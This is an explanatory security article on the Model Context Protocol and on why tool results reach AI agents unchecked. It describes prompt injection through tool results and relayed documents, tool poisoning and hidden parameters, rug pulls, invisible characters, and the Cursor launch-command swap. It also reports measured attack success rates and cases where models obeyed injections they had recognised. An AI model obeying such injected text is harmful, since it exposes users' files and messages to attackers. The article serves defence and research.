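# Checking tool results at runtime: what review at connection leaves open in AI agent protocols

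## How an agent uses a tool, and when anyone checks what the tool says

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. Tools are functions that other software runs, such as a database query, a web search or a weather lookup. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by the AI company Anthropic in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. When the project released the current version on 28 July 2026, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

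An agent reads two kinds of text from a tool. The tool description is the name, explanatory text, parameter schema and other metadata that tell the model what the tool does and how to call it. The tool result is everything that comes back from a call, including error messages. People sometimes review descriptions when they first add a tool, but results usually go straight to the model.

### The parts and the messages

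The host is the application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or over the internet. The host runs a separate client for each server, and that client uses the protocol to communicate with the server. In the design described in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only what it needs for its own work.

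The conversation sits in the model's context window, the text the model can use when it produces its next output. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and the tool descriptions and results.

*Tools*, the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers tool use, has a weather lookup as its running example. Suppose a user in New York asks whether to take an umbrella.

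1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The reply contains one tool, `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and a single required parameter, a city name or zip code.
2. The host puts that description into the context window, and the model reads it along with the user's question.
3. The model produces a request to call `get_weather` with the location "New York". The client sends this to the server as a `tools/call` message.
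4. The server replies with a short piece of text: 72°F, partly cloudy.
5. The host adds the reply to the context window and runs the model again. The model may now answer the user, or it may call another tool, possibly one from a different server.

The description reaches the model at step 2 even if no one ever uses the tool. The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *Jumping the line* (2025) that a description can influence the model as soon as the client connects, before any tool is called.

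The model produces text and never accesses the network itself. The host extracts tool requests from that text, and the client carries them out. Every tool description, outgoing call and result therefore passes through host software, which makes checks possible.

Earlier versions of the protocol opened with a handshake and could keep a session going, but the July 2026 version removed both, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Each request now stands alone, and the server attaches a hint about how long the client may reuse the tool list (five minutes, in the weather example). "Connection" here therefore means the first time a client fetches the tool list. Connection-time review is any check of the server or its descriptions at that moment, and runtime validation is any check of the results, and of the actions that follow from them, while the agent works.

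### Where a check could go

| Moment | What a person or program could check | In use? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the client first contacts the server | Who runs the server, and whether to trust them | Common |
| After the tool list arrives, before the model reads it | The wording of each description | Sometimes, and usually in part |
| After the model requests a call, before the client sends it | The choice of tool and the data about to leave the host | Common |
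| After the result arrives, before the model reads it | The form and the text of the result | Rare |
| After the model has read the result and requests its next action | Whether that action still serves the user's request | Common, through the same approval step as any other call |

The server is usually approved through a prompt or a directory listing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a separate approval prompt for servers defined in a project's configuration file. Anthropic also keeps a public directory, which held more than 950 servers in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Anthropic reviews connectors against its listing criteria but does not audit the security of any MCP server.

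Checks on tool descriptions are less consistent. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP applications by registering tools whose descriptions contained obvious attack patterns (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, 2026). Five accepted the descriptions without scanning them. The other two had partial checks, but neither scanned systematically.

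Outgoing calls get the most attention. By default, OpenAI's API asks the developer to approve each call before any data goes to a remote server, though the developer can switch this off for a single tool or a whole server. Claude Code in its manual mode asks the user before it edits files or runs most commands. In its automatic mode, now the usual starting mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. The protection an approval prompt gives depends on the user. Huang and colleagues found approval dialogs that showed the full arguments only if the user scrolled sideways, and they warn that people who see many prompts start to approve them out of habit.

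A person approving a call sees the arguments but not the reply, which does not exist yet. In the weather example, the only argument is the harmless "New York". Once the developer approves the call, OpenAI's interface calls the server and puts the output into the model's context, and the developer can read that output afterwards in a log entry. An approval prompt of this kind protects against data leaking out in the arguments, but it does not check the output before the model receives it.

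Incoming results get little checking. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) studied twelve software layers on which developers build agents, including OpenAI's bare interface as a baseline. It describes tool responses entering the conversation with no more validation than tool descriptions get, and its code audit found no deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions in any of the twelve. One exception outside the study is Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages. A separate model call usually reads the page, and the main model receives that call's answer instead of the raw text.

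### Why text in a result can steer the model

If a weather report reaches the model unchecked, the model may follow instructions in it, which is a more serious risk than getting the weather wrong. Instructions hidden in material the model reads are called indirect prompt injection, and the model may follow them as if the user had given them. The attacker doesn't need to type anything into the user's application, only to place text where the agent will find it.

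Ordinary software defends against this by keeping code and data apart. A well-built database query treats whatever a customer types into the "name" field as a name, even if it looks like a command. Language models have no equivalent defence, because commands and documents arrive as natural language in the same context window. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful practice but do not amount to a hard security boundary.

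Hosts label each stretch of text with its source (developer, user or tool), and developers train current models to rank instructions by source. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) summarises the ranking, in which the developer's instructions override the user's, and the user's override anything in a tool's output. If models tracked the labels reliably, a command inside a weather report from a tool would have no effect.

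Models do not faithfully track the labels that mark where text comes from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and estimates which source the model attributes to each piece of text. They trained it on identical passages under different labels, so that it could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave an open model a conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning. The probe gave those passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when they were labelled correctly, 83% when all labels were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words. The model identified the passages by their style, which is controlled by whoever writes the text.

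This also affects behaviour. In one of their experiments, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a planted command to upload a secret file. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where it reached 26%. When the page also imitated the model's style of reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70%.

Newer models can be much harder to fool, but they vary widely. Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios, most of them placed in tool descriptions, against 18 models. The attack success rate (the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro, a gap large enough to matter when choosing a model. However, the 0.4% was measured on a fixed set of attacks, mostly adapted from published techniques, and an attacker can keep trying new wording until something works. In the web-page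 experiment, plain commands also had low success rates, but attacks succeeded more often when the researchers changed the style of the text.

### Dishonest servers and relayed text

Somebody has to write the hidden instructions, and who that is makes a great difference to the defence.

Someone who means harm may control the server, either as its operator or as an intruder. That person controls everything the server sends, including tool descriptions, results and error messages, and can choose when to misbehave. Putting malicious instructions in a tool description is called tool poisoning, and it is the best-studied attack on MCP.

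The other possibility is relayed text, where an honest server works as its operator intended but passes on something a stranger wrote. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* gives two demonstrated examples. In one, a file shared through Google Drive could manipulate a chatbot with access to the drive. In the other, a malicious calendar invitation could lead the assistant to disclose the user's emails. Google's software is meant to deliver other people's files and invitations, so it worked correctly in both cases.

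The weather tool is vulnerable to either. A dishonest operator could return anything in place of the forecast. If an honest operator adds a field for storm reports from the public, a stranger could write instructions into that field, but could not change the temperature, the tool's name or its description. The stranger is a weaker attacker than the dishonest operator, but far more people are in a position to attack this way.

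Approving a server addresses the risk of a dishonest operator, but not the risk of a stranger sending hostile content through an honest operator's server. When users approve a calendar server, they judge the company behind it. They can't judge the people who will send invitations next month, because those people haven't written anything yet. The operator's good reputation doesn't help either, since a reputable mail server delivers hostile messages as reliably as friendly ones.

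Approval gives only partial protection, even against a dishonest operator. The operator writes the tool's description, and nothing in the protocol makes the server behave as described. The operator can also change the description or the behaviour after approval, which is known as a rug pull. Approval is still useful for keeping out servers that the user has good reason to distrust. The Gnosis Research Center, at the Illinois Institute of Technology, compares adding an MCP server to installing software and recommends official servers, but its guide lists prompt injection through web pages and files as a separate risk.

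### Time of check, time of use, and complete mediation

Computer security has long recognized the time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something and an attacker changes it before the program uses it. In the textbook case, a program with high privileges checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user makes the name point to a different file, and the program opens that one.

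A rug pull fits this pattern because the reviewer approves one description and the model later reads another. Shaikh and Montaruli classify it as time-of-check to time-of-use, which is entry 367 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. Preventing it requires ensuring that what is used is what was checked. For descriptions, a host can do this by pinning, which means storing a hash of the approved text and refusing or flagging any version that does not match.

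Hostile tool results differ from changes made after a check, because nobody checked the results in the first place. The reviewer looked at the tool's description, and the result is a separate object created later. Shaikh and Montaruli file injection through tool results under a different entry, number 74, which covers injection in general. The difference matters in practice because pinning cannot help with results. A weather report, for example, has to change from day to day, so it cannot be required to match yesterday's hash.

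Complete mediation fits tool results better. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their 1975 design principles for protecting information in computers. It means that a system should check every access to every object, not only the first. They also advised being suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the outcome of an earlier check. A user's approval of a server in March is one such remembered outcome.

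A host can follow the principle closely for an agent's actions, because every tool call passes through host code and an administrator can set rules in advance, such as whether the agent may send mail to outside addresses. The principle is harder to apply to tool results. The host can intercept each result, but it must then judge whether any sentence in it will sway the model, which a table of permissions cannot determine.

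Another mismatch is that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle concerns accesses, and an access to a file is over once the program has read it, whereas text in a context window stays there. The model processes that text again at every later step, so a sentence planted in the third tool result can influence the thirtieth call, long after the host could have inspected the result on arrival. To catch that, the host has to consider the third result when it checks the thirtieth call.

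## Why tool results reach the model unchecked

The host could check every tool result, but most hosts don't, and the reasons begin with the protocol, which makes the check optional.

### The wording of the specification

Under Model Context Protocol's first specification for tools, dated 5 November 2024, servers "MUST" sanitise tool outputs and clients "SHOULD" validate tool results before passing them to the model. In internet standards, MUST marks an absolute requirement, while a developer may disregard a SHOULD for a good reason. A client can therefore pass every result to the model without validating it and still conform to the protocol.

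So the binding duty to sanitise tool results falls on the server. This gives no protection against a dishonest operator, who won't remove his own attack. Even an honest operator has no definition of what sanitising means here. In ordinary software it means neutralising whatever the next program might read as a command. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from an industry group whose contributors include staff of Anthropic, Google and IBM, recommends encoding output to suit its destination, such as a database query, a shell or a web page. Those languages have special characters that software can neutralise, but English doesn't. A mail server could delete sentences that look like orders, but it would then deliver altered mail, and a user who asked what a suspicious message says would get the wrong answer.

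Twenty months later, both sentences stand unchanged in the July 2026 text. In 2024 the protocol had nothing for a client to validate a result against, but Model Context Protocol has since added the output schema, a machine-readable statement of the structure a tool's result should have. A server that declares one must return structured results that match it, and clients should check that they do. For those tools, "validate" now has one definite meaning. The weather server can declare that the temperature is a number, and the client can reject anything else.

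But the schema is optional, and "validate" remains vague for everything it doesn't cover. The specification defines no test that a valid result must pass. It doesn't specify whether the client should look for hidden instructions, or what the client should do with a result that fails (drop it, cut out a sentence, ask the user). A developer whose client only confirms that a reply is well-formed JSON, the data format MCP uses, could fairly claim to have followed the recommendation.

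In contrast, the specification also recommends that clients pass a failed tool's error message to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. Its example is a message that a departure date is invalid and must be in the future. That message is useful precisely because it directs the model's next step, so a client can't simply block every result that does so.

The Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are hints about how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It has no equivalent rule for tool results. The project's separate security guide, *Security Best Practices* (2025), complements the authorization specification, which covers who may connect and on whose behalf.

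A stricter word, such as MUST, might not change much. The protocol governs messages between client and server, and no message shows what the host did with a result afterwards. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) quotes the project's own admission that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Still, a MUST would have made clear to developers who was responsible for the check, which they have disagreed about ever since.

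### What agent frameworks do with a server's text

Many developers use a framework instead of writing the code between client and model. A framework is a library, such as LangChain, that fetches the tool list, presents it to the model, carries out the calls and returns the results. It would be a natural place for a check, since one fix would reach every application built on it.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested whether this layer adds any protection. They ran 45 attack scenarios on every pairing of 12 configurations (11 frameworks and OpenAI's bare interface) with 18 models, for a total of 9,720 combinations. In each run, the agent was connected to a legitimate server, with tools for reading and writing files and sending web requests, and a malicious server, whose tools contained poisoned text. The researchers planted a secret in a folder the agent could read, gave the agent a harmless task, and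 monitored a web address that stood in for the attacker's. The tools actually ran in these tests, whereas earlier benchmarks had mostly recorded whether a model requested the harmful call.

After they set aside errors and unsupported combinations, 2,113 of 9,215 attacks succeeded, or 22.9%. That figure pools outcomes of very different seriousness:

| What happened | Attacks | Share of successes |
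|---|---|---|
| The secret arrived at the monitored address | 255 | 12.1% |
| The agent contacted the address without sending the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The agent carried out a call that served the attack, but the address recorded nothing | 1,371 | 64.9% |

Counting only proven theft, which gives 2.8% of all attacks instead of 22.9%, is too strict. In 1,067 of the runs in the last row, the agent sent its call to a tool on the malicious server itself, which logged the call and returned a dummy reply. A real attacker would have received whatever that call contained. In most of the other runs in that row, the agent read the planted file and no data left the machine.

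The frameworks made almost no difference on average. Nine of the twelve configurations averaged between 23.4% and 26.1%, including the bare OpenAI interface at 25.3%. For a given model, however, the best and worst of the nine typically differed by about 10 percentage points, and for Llama 4 Maverick they differed by 36.5. A team that has already chosen a model may therefore see a real difference between frameworks, though not because any framework inspects the text.

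Two frameworks had lower attack success rates by accident. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, does not allow two tools with the same name, and in 14 of the 45 scenarios the malicious server had copied the name of an honest tool. Registration therefore failed in 250 runs before the attack reached the model. Without those runs, 123 of 492 attacks succeeded, or 25%, which is similar to the other frameworks' rates. AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completes the outgoing calls specified in the poisoned text. The model still requests them, and Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a hardened choice, because a different way of executing calls would let them through. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code.

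Five of the other frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, fail or drop a tool when two tools have the same name. To keep the test running, the researchers merged the tool lists beforehand and kept the malicious version. That is reasonable for measuring how models respond to poisoned text, but it may have kept these frameworks from being protected by chance, as Pydantic AI was. The comparison therefore makes Pydantic AI look somewhat better than it should.

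The choice of model mattered far more, as the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Nova Pro showed. Newer models are not reliably safer. Attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against Anthropic's three newest models in the test, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for its older ones. But they succeeded 43.7% of the time against Mistral Large 3, up from 21.6% against its predecessor. Models sometimes carry out an instruction even after identifying it as a prompt injection, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in four of its ten failures.

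The study's headline figure of 22.9% does not estimate how often a hostile tool result would succeed, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Twenty-six of the 45 scenarios put the attack in a tool description. The researchers list injection through tool results as a separate class and built scenarios for it, but their published breakdown of success rates has no row for it. The row for "streaming injection", at 22.5%, is not a substitute, because that scenario made claims about streaming inside a tool description and never used the stream. The attacker also controls a server in every scenario, so the study does not cover attacks in which a third party's text passes through an honest server.

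The code audit has the same limit. For each of the 11 frameworks, Shaikh and Montaruli located the place where a tool description enters the model's context unaltered, but they did not trace the path of results in the same way. None of the frameworks checked descriptions for instructions, embedded web addresses or encoded text, and none compared a new tool list with the previous one. Some had features that could be mistaken for a defence. Agno can ask the user before it runs a tool, but it doesn't examine the text that led the model to request the call. The sandbox in smolagents limits the damage code can do, but only after the model has followed the instructions.

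### What the vendors replied

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations: two to LangChain and one each to Microsoft (for its AutoGen framework), deepset (for Haystack) and the maintainers of MCP's own software kit. The recipients rejected all five. The researchers call this an accountability vacuum, which is a fair description of the overall outcome, but the individual replies are more sensible than the phrase implies.

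LangChain replied to the first report that its library should pass on exactly what the server supplied, and that "this is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Most programmers would recognise the principle, since a database driver that silently removed suspicious rows would be defective. A library's developers also can't know which application will use it. An order hidden in a web page is a threat to a customer-support agent, but a security analyst's tool needs that text for study. This argument is about where the check belongs, however, and it works only if someone further along performs one. It applies equally to dishonest servers and to relayed text, and by itself protects against neither. LangChain also closed a second report, about a function that silently skips schema validation for all MCP tools, as "functioning as intended". The argument fits that refusal poorly,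 because checking a value against a declared schema doesn't require the library to judge or alter any text.

Microsoft replied that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted. deepset similarly said that users should vet an outside server as they would any other outside service, though it agreed to make this clearer in its documentation. This reasoning is fairly strong for a server on the user's own machine. Coalition for Secure AI points out that a local server typically runs with the same privileges as the user. Someone who controls such a server can read the user's files directly and has little need to trick a model into doing it.

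A remote server, by contrast, sees only what the agent sends it. Its operator uses prompt injection to reach anything else. The NSA describes a demonstration in which an agent was connected to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions got the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The malicious server showed harmless text at installation and switched to the hostile version after its second use, so a user who vetted it at installation would have found nothing wrong.

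The trusted-server argument fails when a server relays text written by someone else. The Coalition for Secure AI cites a demonstration involving Supabase, a database service, in which researchers showed that text in a customer's support ticket could lead an agent such as Cursor to expose private tables through a server with direct access to the database. The server was as trustworthy as Supabase's documentation promised, and the attacker only had to submit a support ticket. Microsoft and deepset were responding to reports about malicious tool definitions, so they may not have considered this case, but their users will have to.

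The best of the replies came from the maintainers of the MCP software kit. Answering a report about rug pulls, they wrote that protection comes from "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They are plainly right about the notification, since a dishonest server won't announce that it has changed its tools. Host-side review addresses both threats, because a host can examine an outgoing call without knowing whether the operator or a stranger wrote the text that prompted it.

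Even so, reviewing calls can't stop every attack. Some attacks need no further call because they target the user with a false answer or a link that leads somewhere other than it appears to. When Huang and colleagues tried to make seven MCP applications display a deceptive link, Cursor produced one whose destination the user couldn't see, and Continue produced one whose destination appeared only when the user pointed at it. Review also needs a competent reviewer, and a person who has already approved forty calls that afternoon provides little protection.

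All of these replies shift the work towards the host or the model. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues found that the hosts were poorly equipped to do it. Of the seven applications, only Cline matched text against known injection patterns and warned the user. Claude Desktop also did well, but the researchers credit the model's refusals rather than any check in the application. They found no injection detection in Cursor, Continue or Langflow. Those versions are a year old, and the tests used poisoned descriptions instead of results, so the ranking may not hold for tool results today. The reliance on the model's judgement is harder to remove. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no model provider guarantees resistance to injection, and that an update could alter that resistance without any framework detecting the change.

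### Why results are harder to check than descriptions

Suppose a framework accepted responsibility tomorrow. It would find results a much harder object to check than descriptions.

Tool results are hard to check partly because almost any content can be legitimate. A tool description is only supposed to explain the tool, so a reviewer can check whether each sentence helps to do that. A mention of the user's password file would be suspicious there, but a web search can return a page on any subject, including password files and prompt injection. Reviewers have no similar test for emails or web pages, because the tool is supposed to fetch whatever they contain.

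Tool results also arrive more often than tool lists. All twelve configurations in Shaikh and Montaruli's study request the tool list at most once per session, whereas every call returns a new result. If a checker wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, a user connecting to a server with ten tools would see a false alarm about once in ten connections, while already considering whether to trust the server. An agent that makes 200 calls per session would produce about two false alarms, each in the middle of a task. If the checker is itself a language model, the developer also pays for 200 extra model calls and the user waits for them. Developers see these drawbacks immediately, while the attack that the checker would have stopped may never come.

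Finally, pinning can't help with results, because a result has no approved version to compare it with. The July 2026 specification has widened this gap between descriptions and results by making descriptions steadier. A server may vary its tool list between connections only according to what the user has authorised, and it should list its tools in a consistent order. A host can therefore treat an unexpected difference in the list as a warning sign, but it has to judge each result on its own.

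### What official guidance recommends

Security bodies' recommendations have been firmer than the protocol's. OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software risks, covers the problem in *MCP06:2025* (2025), an entry in its top ten list of risks for MCP.

| Guidance | Position on tool results | Checks it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 | Content an agent retrieves is untrusted data | Strip metadata and invisible characters, record each source, filter phrases that resemble instructions, require human approval for sensitive actions |
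| Coalition for Secure AI, January 2026 | All data from a server, tool responses included, needs the same validation as user input | Injection detection, strict JSON schemas |
| NSA, May 2026 | No output deserves implicit trust, even from components already vetted | Length limits, keyword scans, rate limits, rules specific to the application, injection detection, logging |

The three agree on the main point. The NSA's version, that vetting a component does not vet its output, is the most direct answer to anyone who relies on connection-time review. Each also goes further than the specification, but none is binding on developers, and none gives a detection rate that a check should reach or explains how to measure one.

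Some details of OWASP's guidance deserve caution. It suggests rejecting content that contains dangerous verbs or tool names unless a person has reviewed it, but its examples of suspicious phrases include "delete", "export" and "send to", which are common in ordinary business email. The same page's checklist describes placing the developer's instructions after retrieved content as a weakness, but its advice recommends placing them there. OWASP's *MCP Top 10* is still a beta release, which may explain the contradiction.

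Sources also define "tool poisoning" differently. OWASP's top ten includes a tool's outputs in its definition. The Coalition for Secure AI uses the term only for tool definitions and calls hostile instructions in documents, databases or API responses "resource content poisoning". A buyer whose supplier promises protection against tool poisoning should ask which definition the supplier means, because under the narrower one the product may never check tool results.

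Some guidance gives results less attention. OWASP's summary of its own *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* (2025) lists authentication, authorisation, sandboxing, server discovery, governance and human oversight among the remedies. Most of these concern which servers to admit and what they may reach, and the summary mentions no check on what the servers return.

The guidance also leaves open which component should check tool results, a question on which the vendors disagreed. The Coalition for Secure AI assigns the task to "guardrails", which could sit almost anywhere. The NSA wants each tool's output inspected before it reaches the next stage. It mentions MCP-aware security proxies as one way to do this, but describes them as limited and still maturing, and advises caution where the data is sensitive.

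### Whether other ways of connecting tools differ

None of this is unique to MCP. In plain function calling, the older arrangement, a developer writes the functions and their descriptions into the application and passes them to the model directly. With no outside server to supply the descriptions, tool poisoning largely disappears, unless the developer copies descriptions from elsewhere. The problem of relayed text remains, because a function that fetches email returns the same hostile message with or without MCP, and the developer's own code adds it to the conversation. The 25.3% for OpenAI's bare interface shows that removing the framework doesn't reduce protection, but it doesn't measure plain function calling, because the poisoned descriptions in that test still came from an MCP server.

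WebMCP is a proposed browser interface that lets a web page offer its own functions as tools to an agent in the browser. The page supplies both the tool descriptions and the results. The tools appear when the page loads, so the user never installs or configures a server and has no obvious occasion to review one. A browser could ask the user to approve each site, but the user would then be judging the site's owner, much as when approving an MCP server. That judgement would not cover customer reviews returned by a shop's tool, because the customers write them.

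Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to other agents. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills, and a client can review the card much as it would a tool description. But the agent's later replies are written by another language model, which may have read hostile text. The NSA warns that, in agent systems generally, one agent assumes another's output is valid, and instructions hidden in that output can pass down a chain of agents. The Coalition for Secure AI wants AI-generated text to face the same checks as text from a user. The host at the end of such a chain sees only the last agent's reply, and unless the agents pass along a record of their sources, it can't tell which web pages or messages shaped that reply.

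## Reviewing tool descriptions at connection, and what that review misses

A host can review tool descriptions far more thoroughly than most do now. In a sound review, it shows the reviewer everything the model will read, scans it, and resolves clashes between tool names. The host then pins the approved version and checks every tool list the client fetches later against that version.

### What the reviewer has to see

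A server can also put text in a tool's input schema, where each parameter has its own description that the model reads when it fills in the arguments. *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, a post that introduces a signing scheme for tool descriptions, gives an example with a weather tool. An attacker adds a text parameter called `context` and writes in its description that the model should put the user's recent messages there to improve the forecast. The main description stays the same, so a reviewer who reads only that text won't see the addition.

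Attackers can also hide text from a reviewer who looks at everything. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) lists zero-width characters, which take up no room on the screen, and homoglyphs, which look like ordinary letters but are different characters to a computer. An approval screen should therefore show the complete definition, including the schema, and mark these characters.

Some tools have no description, so a reviewer has only a name and a schema. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and found that 2,170 of the tools, or 11.3%, had no description. MCP's Python kit can take the description from a function's docstring, a comment at the top of the code, and the researchers suspect that some developers don't realise this.

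### What a scanner catches

The frameworks had no scanner of this kind, so Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple one to see how much it would help. It looks for commands followed by a tool name or web address, for encoded text, and for descriptions longer than 500 characters. They ran it on the 95 descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers. A scenario counted as rejected if the scanner flagged any description in it.

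| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| Length | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The instruction check caught every attack that the checks detected. The encoding check missed the encoded attacks because it looked for Base64 and hexadecimal, and the attacks used ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The length check found nothing that the instruction check had missed.

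Some of the 25 missed scenarios put the attack outside the description. In others, the instruction was written as a policy statement, appeared in another language, centred on a file path or used invisible characters. Some of these gaps are more dangerous than others. Attacks in Chinese or German that were worded as compliance rules succeeded 66% of the time, whereas the study's Unicode-encoding attack failed in all 209 runs. The 44.4% figure gives both kinds equal weight, so it is a poor measure of how much harm the scanner would prevent.

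Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that referred to another tool on the same server, such as "Use read_text_file instead". Such references are good documentation because they stop the model from choosing the wrong tool, but poisoned descriptions often also contain commands that name a tool. A host can identify which server supplied each tool, so it could flag only references to tools on other servers. This would eliminate the six false alarms, but an attacker could get around it by adding a second tool on the same server to receive the stolen data and referring to that tool.

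At a false-alarm rate of 7.2% per description, a harmless server with ten tools would trigger at least one false alarm about 53% of the time, if false alarms were independent. A scanner like this one is better used to highlight sentences for a reviewer than to block servers automatically.

### Clashing names and the Cursor flaw

The Model Context Protocol specification asks each server to give its tools unique names, but two servers may use the same name. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes an attacker who copies the name, description, schema and claimed publisher of a document scanner. The user sees two identical entries, or the client treats them as duplicates and keeps the wrong one. The specification recommends that clients tell such tools apart, for example by adding a server identifier to each name. It warns against using the name a server reports for itself, since another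 server may report the same one. A label chosen by the user or the host is safer and keeps the two tools separate, but a model reading two identical descriptions may still pick the attacker's tool.

Tying an approval to a name is also unsafe. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed how an attacker could exploit Cursor's handling of a project's MCP configuration file. Each entry in the file gives a server's name, the command that starts it and that command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry once and afterwards recognised it by name alone.

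Developers often share this file through a project's repository. An attacker with write access could add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then swap in a command that gave the attacker remote control of the colleague's machine. Cursor ran the new command without prompting for approval again, and reran it whenever the colleague opened the project. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw's severity score as 7.2 out of 10.

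This was a rug pull of the launch command, not of a tool description. The attacker did not need to deceive a language model, because Cursor executed the command directly. Checking descriptions would not have helped, because a local server has to start before it can send any. A host therefore needs to pin the launch command as well. Charikov and colleagues at the security firm Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Any change to an entry, even one extra space, now brings the approval prompt back.

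### How pinning works

Pinning relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a 256-bit digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with that digest.

The difficulty is deciding what "the same text" means. MCP sends definitions as JSON, and a server can list the same fields in a different order, or with different spacing, without changing their meaning. A host that hashed the raw message would raise alarms over nothing. The Canonical Tool Manifest Specification, which *CTMS* (2026) published in June, solves this by converting every definition to one standard form:

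1. Take seven fields from the definition: name, title, description, input schema, output schema, annotations and execution constraints. Omit any that the tool doesn't have.
2. Replace each reference inside a schema with the material it points to, so that the digest covers that material too.
3. Write the result according to the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the fields, removes the spaces between them and fixes how numbers look.
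4. Compute the SHA-256 digest of the result.

The weather tool with the added parameter shows the effect. In standard form, the list of parameters in the honest version looks like this:

```
{"location":{"description":"City name or zip code","type":"string"},
 "units":{"enum":["celsius","fahrenheit"],"type":"string"}}
```

(The line break is only for the page.) The attacker's version has one more entry, which comes first because the fields are in alphabetical order:

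```
{"context":{"description":"...","type":"string"},
 "location":{"description":"City name or zip code","type":"string"},
 "units":{"enum":["celsius","fahrenheit"],"type":"string"}}
```

In the demonstration from *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, the digest of the original tool definition begins `e6a93f2df05d6ace`. After an attacker adds a hidden parameter, the digest begins `c06855bebc55cee2`, and the client blocks the tool. A reviewer can't tell from the digests what changed or whether it matters, so a host should also keep the approved text and display how the new one differs.

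The standard form doesn't alter the characters themselves. *SPEC Tool Signing v1*, another proposed scheme, states that the canonical rules don't merge characters that look alike. An invisible character added after approval therefore changes the digest, even though a reviewer couldn't see it.

Anything outside the seven fields can change without altering the digest. For example, the July 2026 specification lets a tool have icons, which CTMS version 1.0 doesn't cover, so a server could replace a tool's icon with another company's logo. This might affect the user, though not the model. *SPEC Tool Signing v1* avoids this gap by covering the whole definition except the signature.

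Pinning doesn't require the server operator's cooperation, and software for it already exists. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes MCP-Scan, which pins descriptions and scans them for poisoned text.

### What a signature adds

A pin protects the user only after the first approval. If the user approves a poisoned description, the host will keep accepting it. A signature provides evidence of a description's origin before anyone approves it.

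Under CTMS, the publisher signs the standard form through Sigstore, a public signing service. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate tied to that account and records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. The client checks the signature, recomputes the digest from the definition the server sent, and blocks the tool if the digests differ. This would expose an intruder who rewrote the descriptions on an honest company's server, even to a user connecting for the first time.

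A signature is much less useful against a dishonest publisher, who can sign a poisoned description. The post acknowledges this, and also that an attacker could alter the text before an honest publisher signs it. The client must also know which publisher to expect, because a valid signature from an unknown account proves very little.

Bhatt and colleagues proposed an earlier design, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). Each signed tool definition includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs. Publishers can sign with their own keys or use OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting access, to have an identity provider vouch for the tool. The client rejects definitions with invalid signatures and asks the user to approve any new tool or version. It then stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.

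Bhatt and colleagues' sample code looks too lenient when a tool changes without a new version number. ETDI requires a new number for every change, so a missing one means that the publisher broke the rules or that someone else has the signing key. The code logs this as tampering but still lets the user approve the tool. Blocking it would be safer, because people readily click through prompts.

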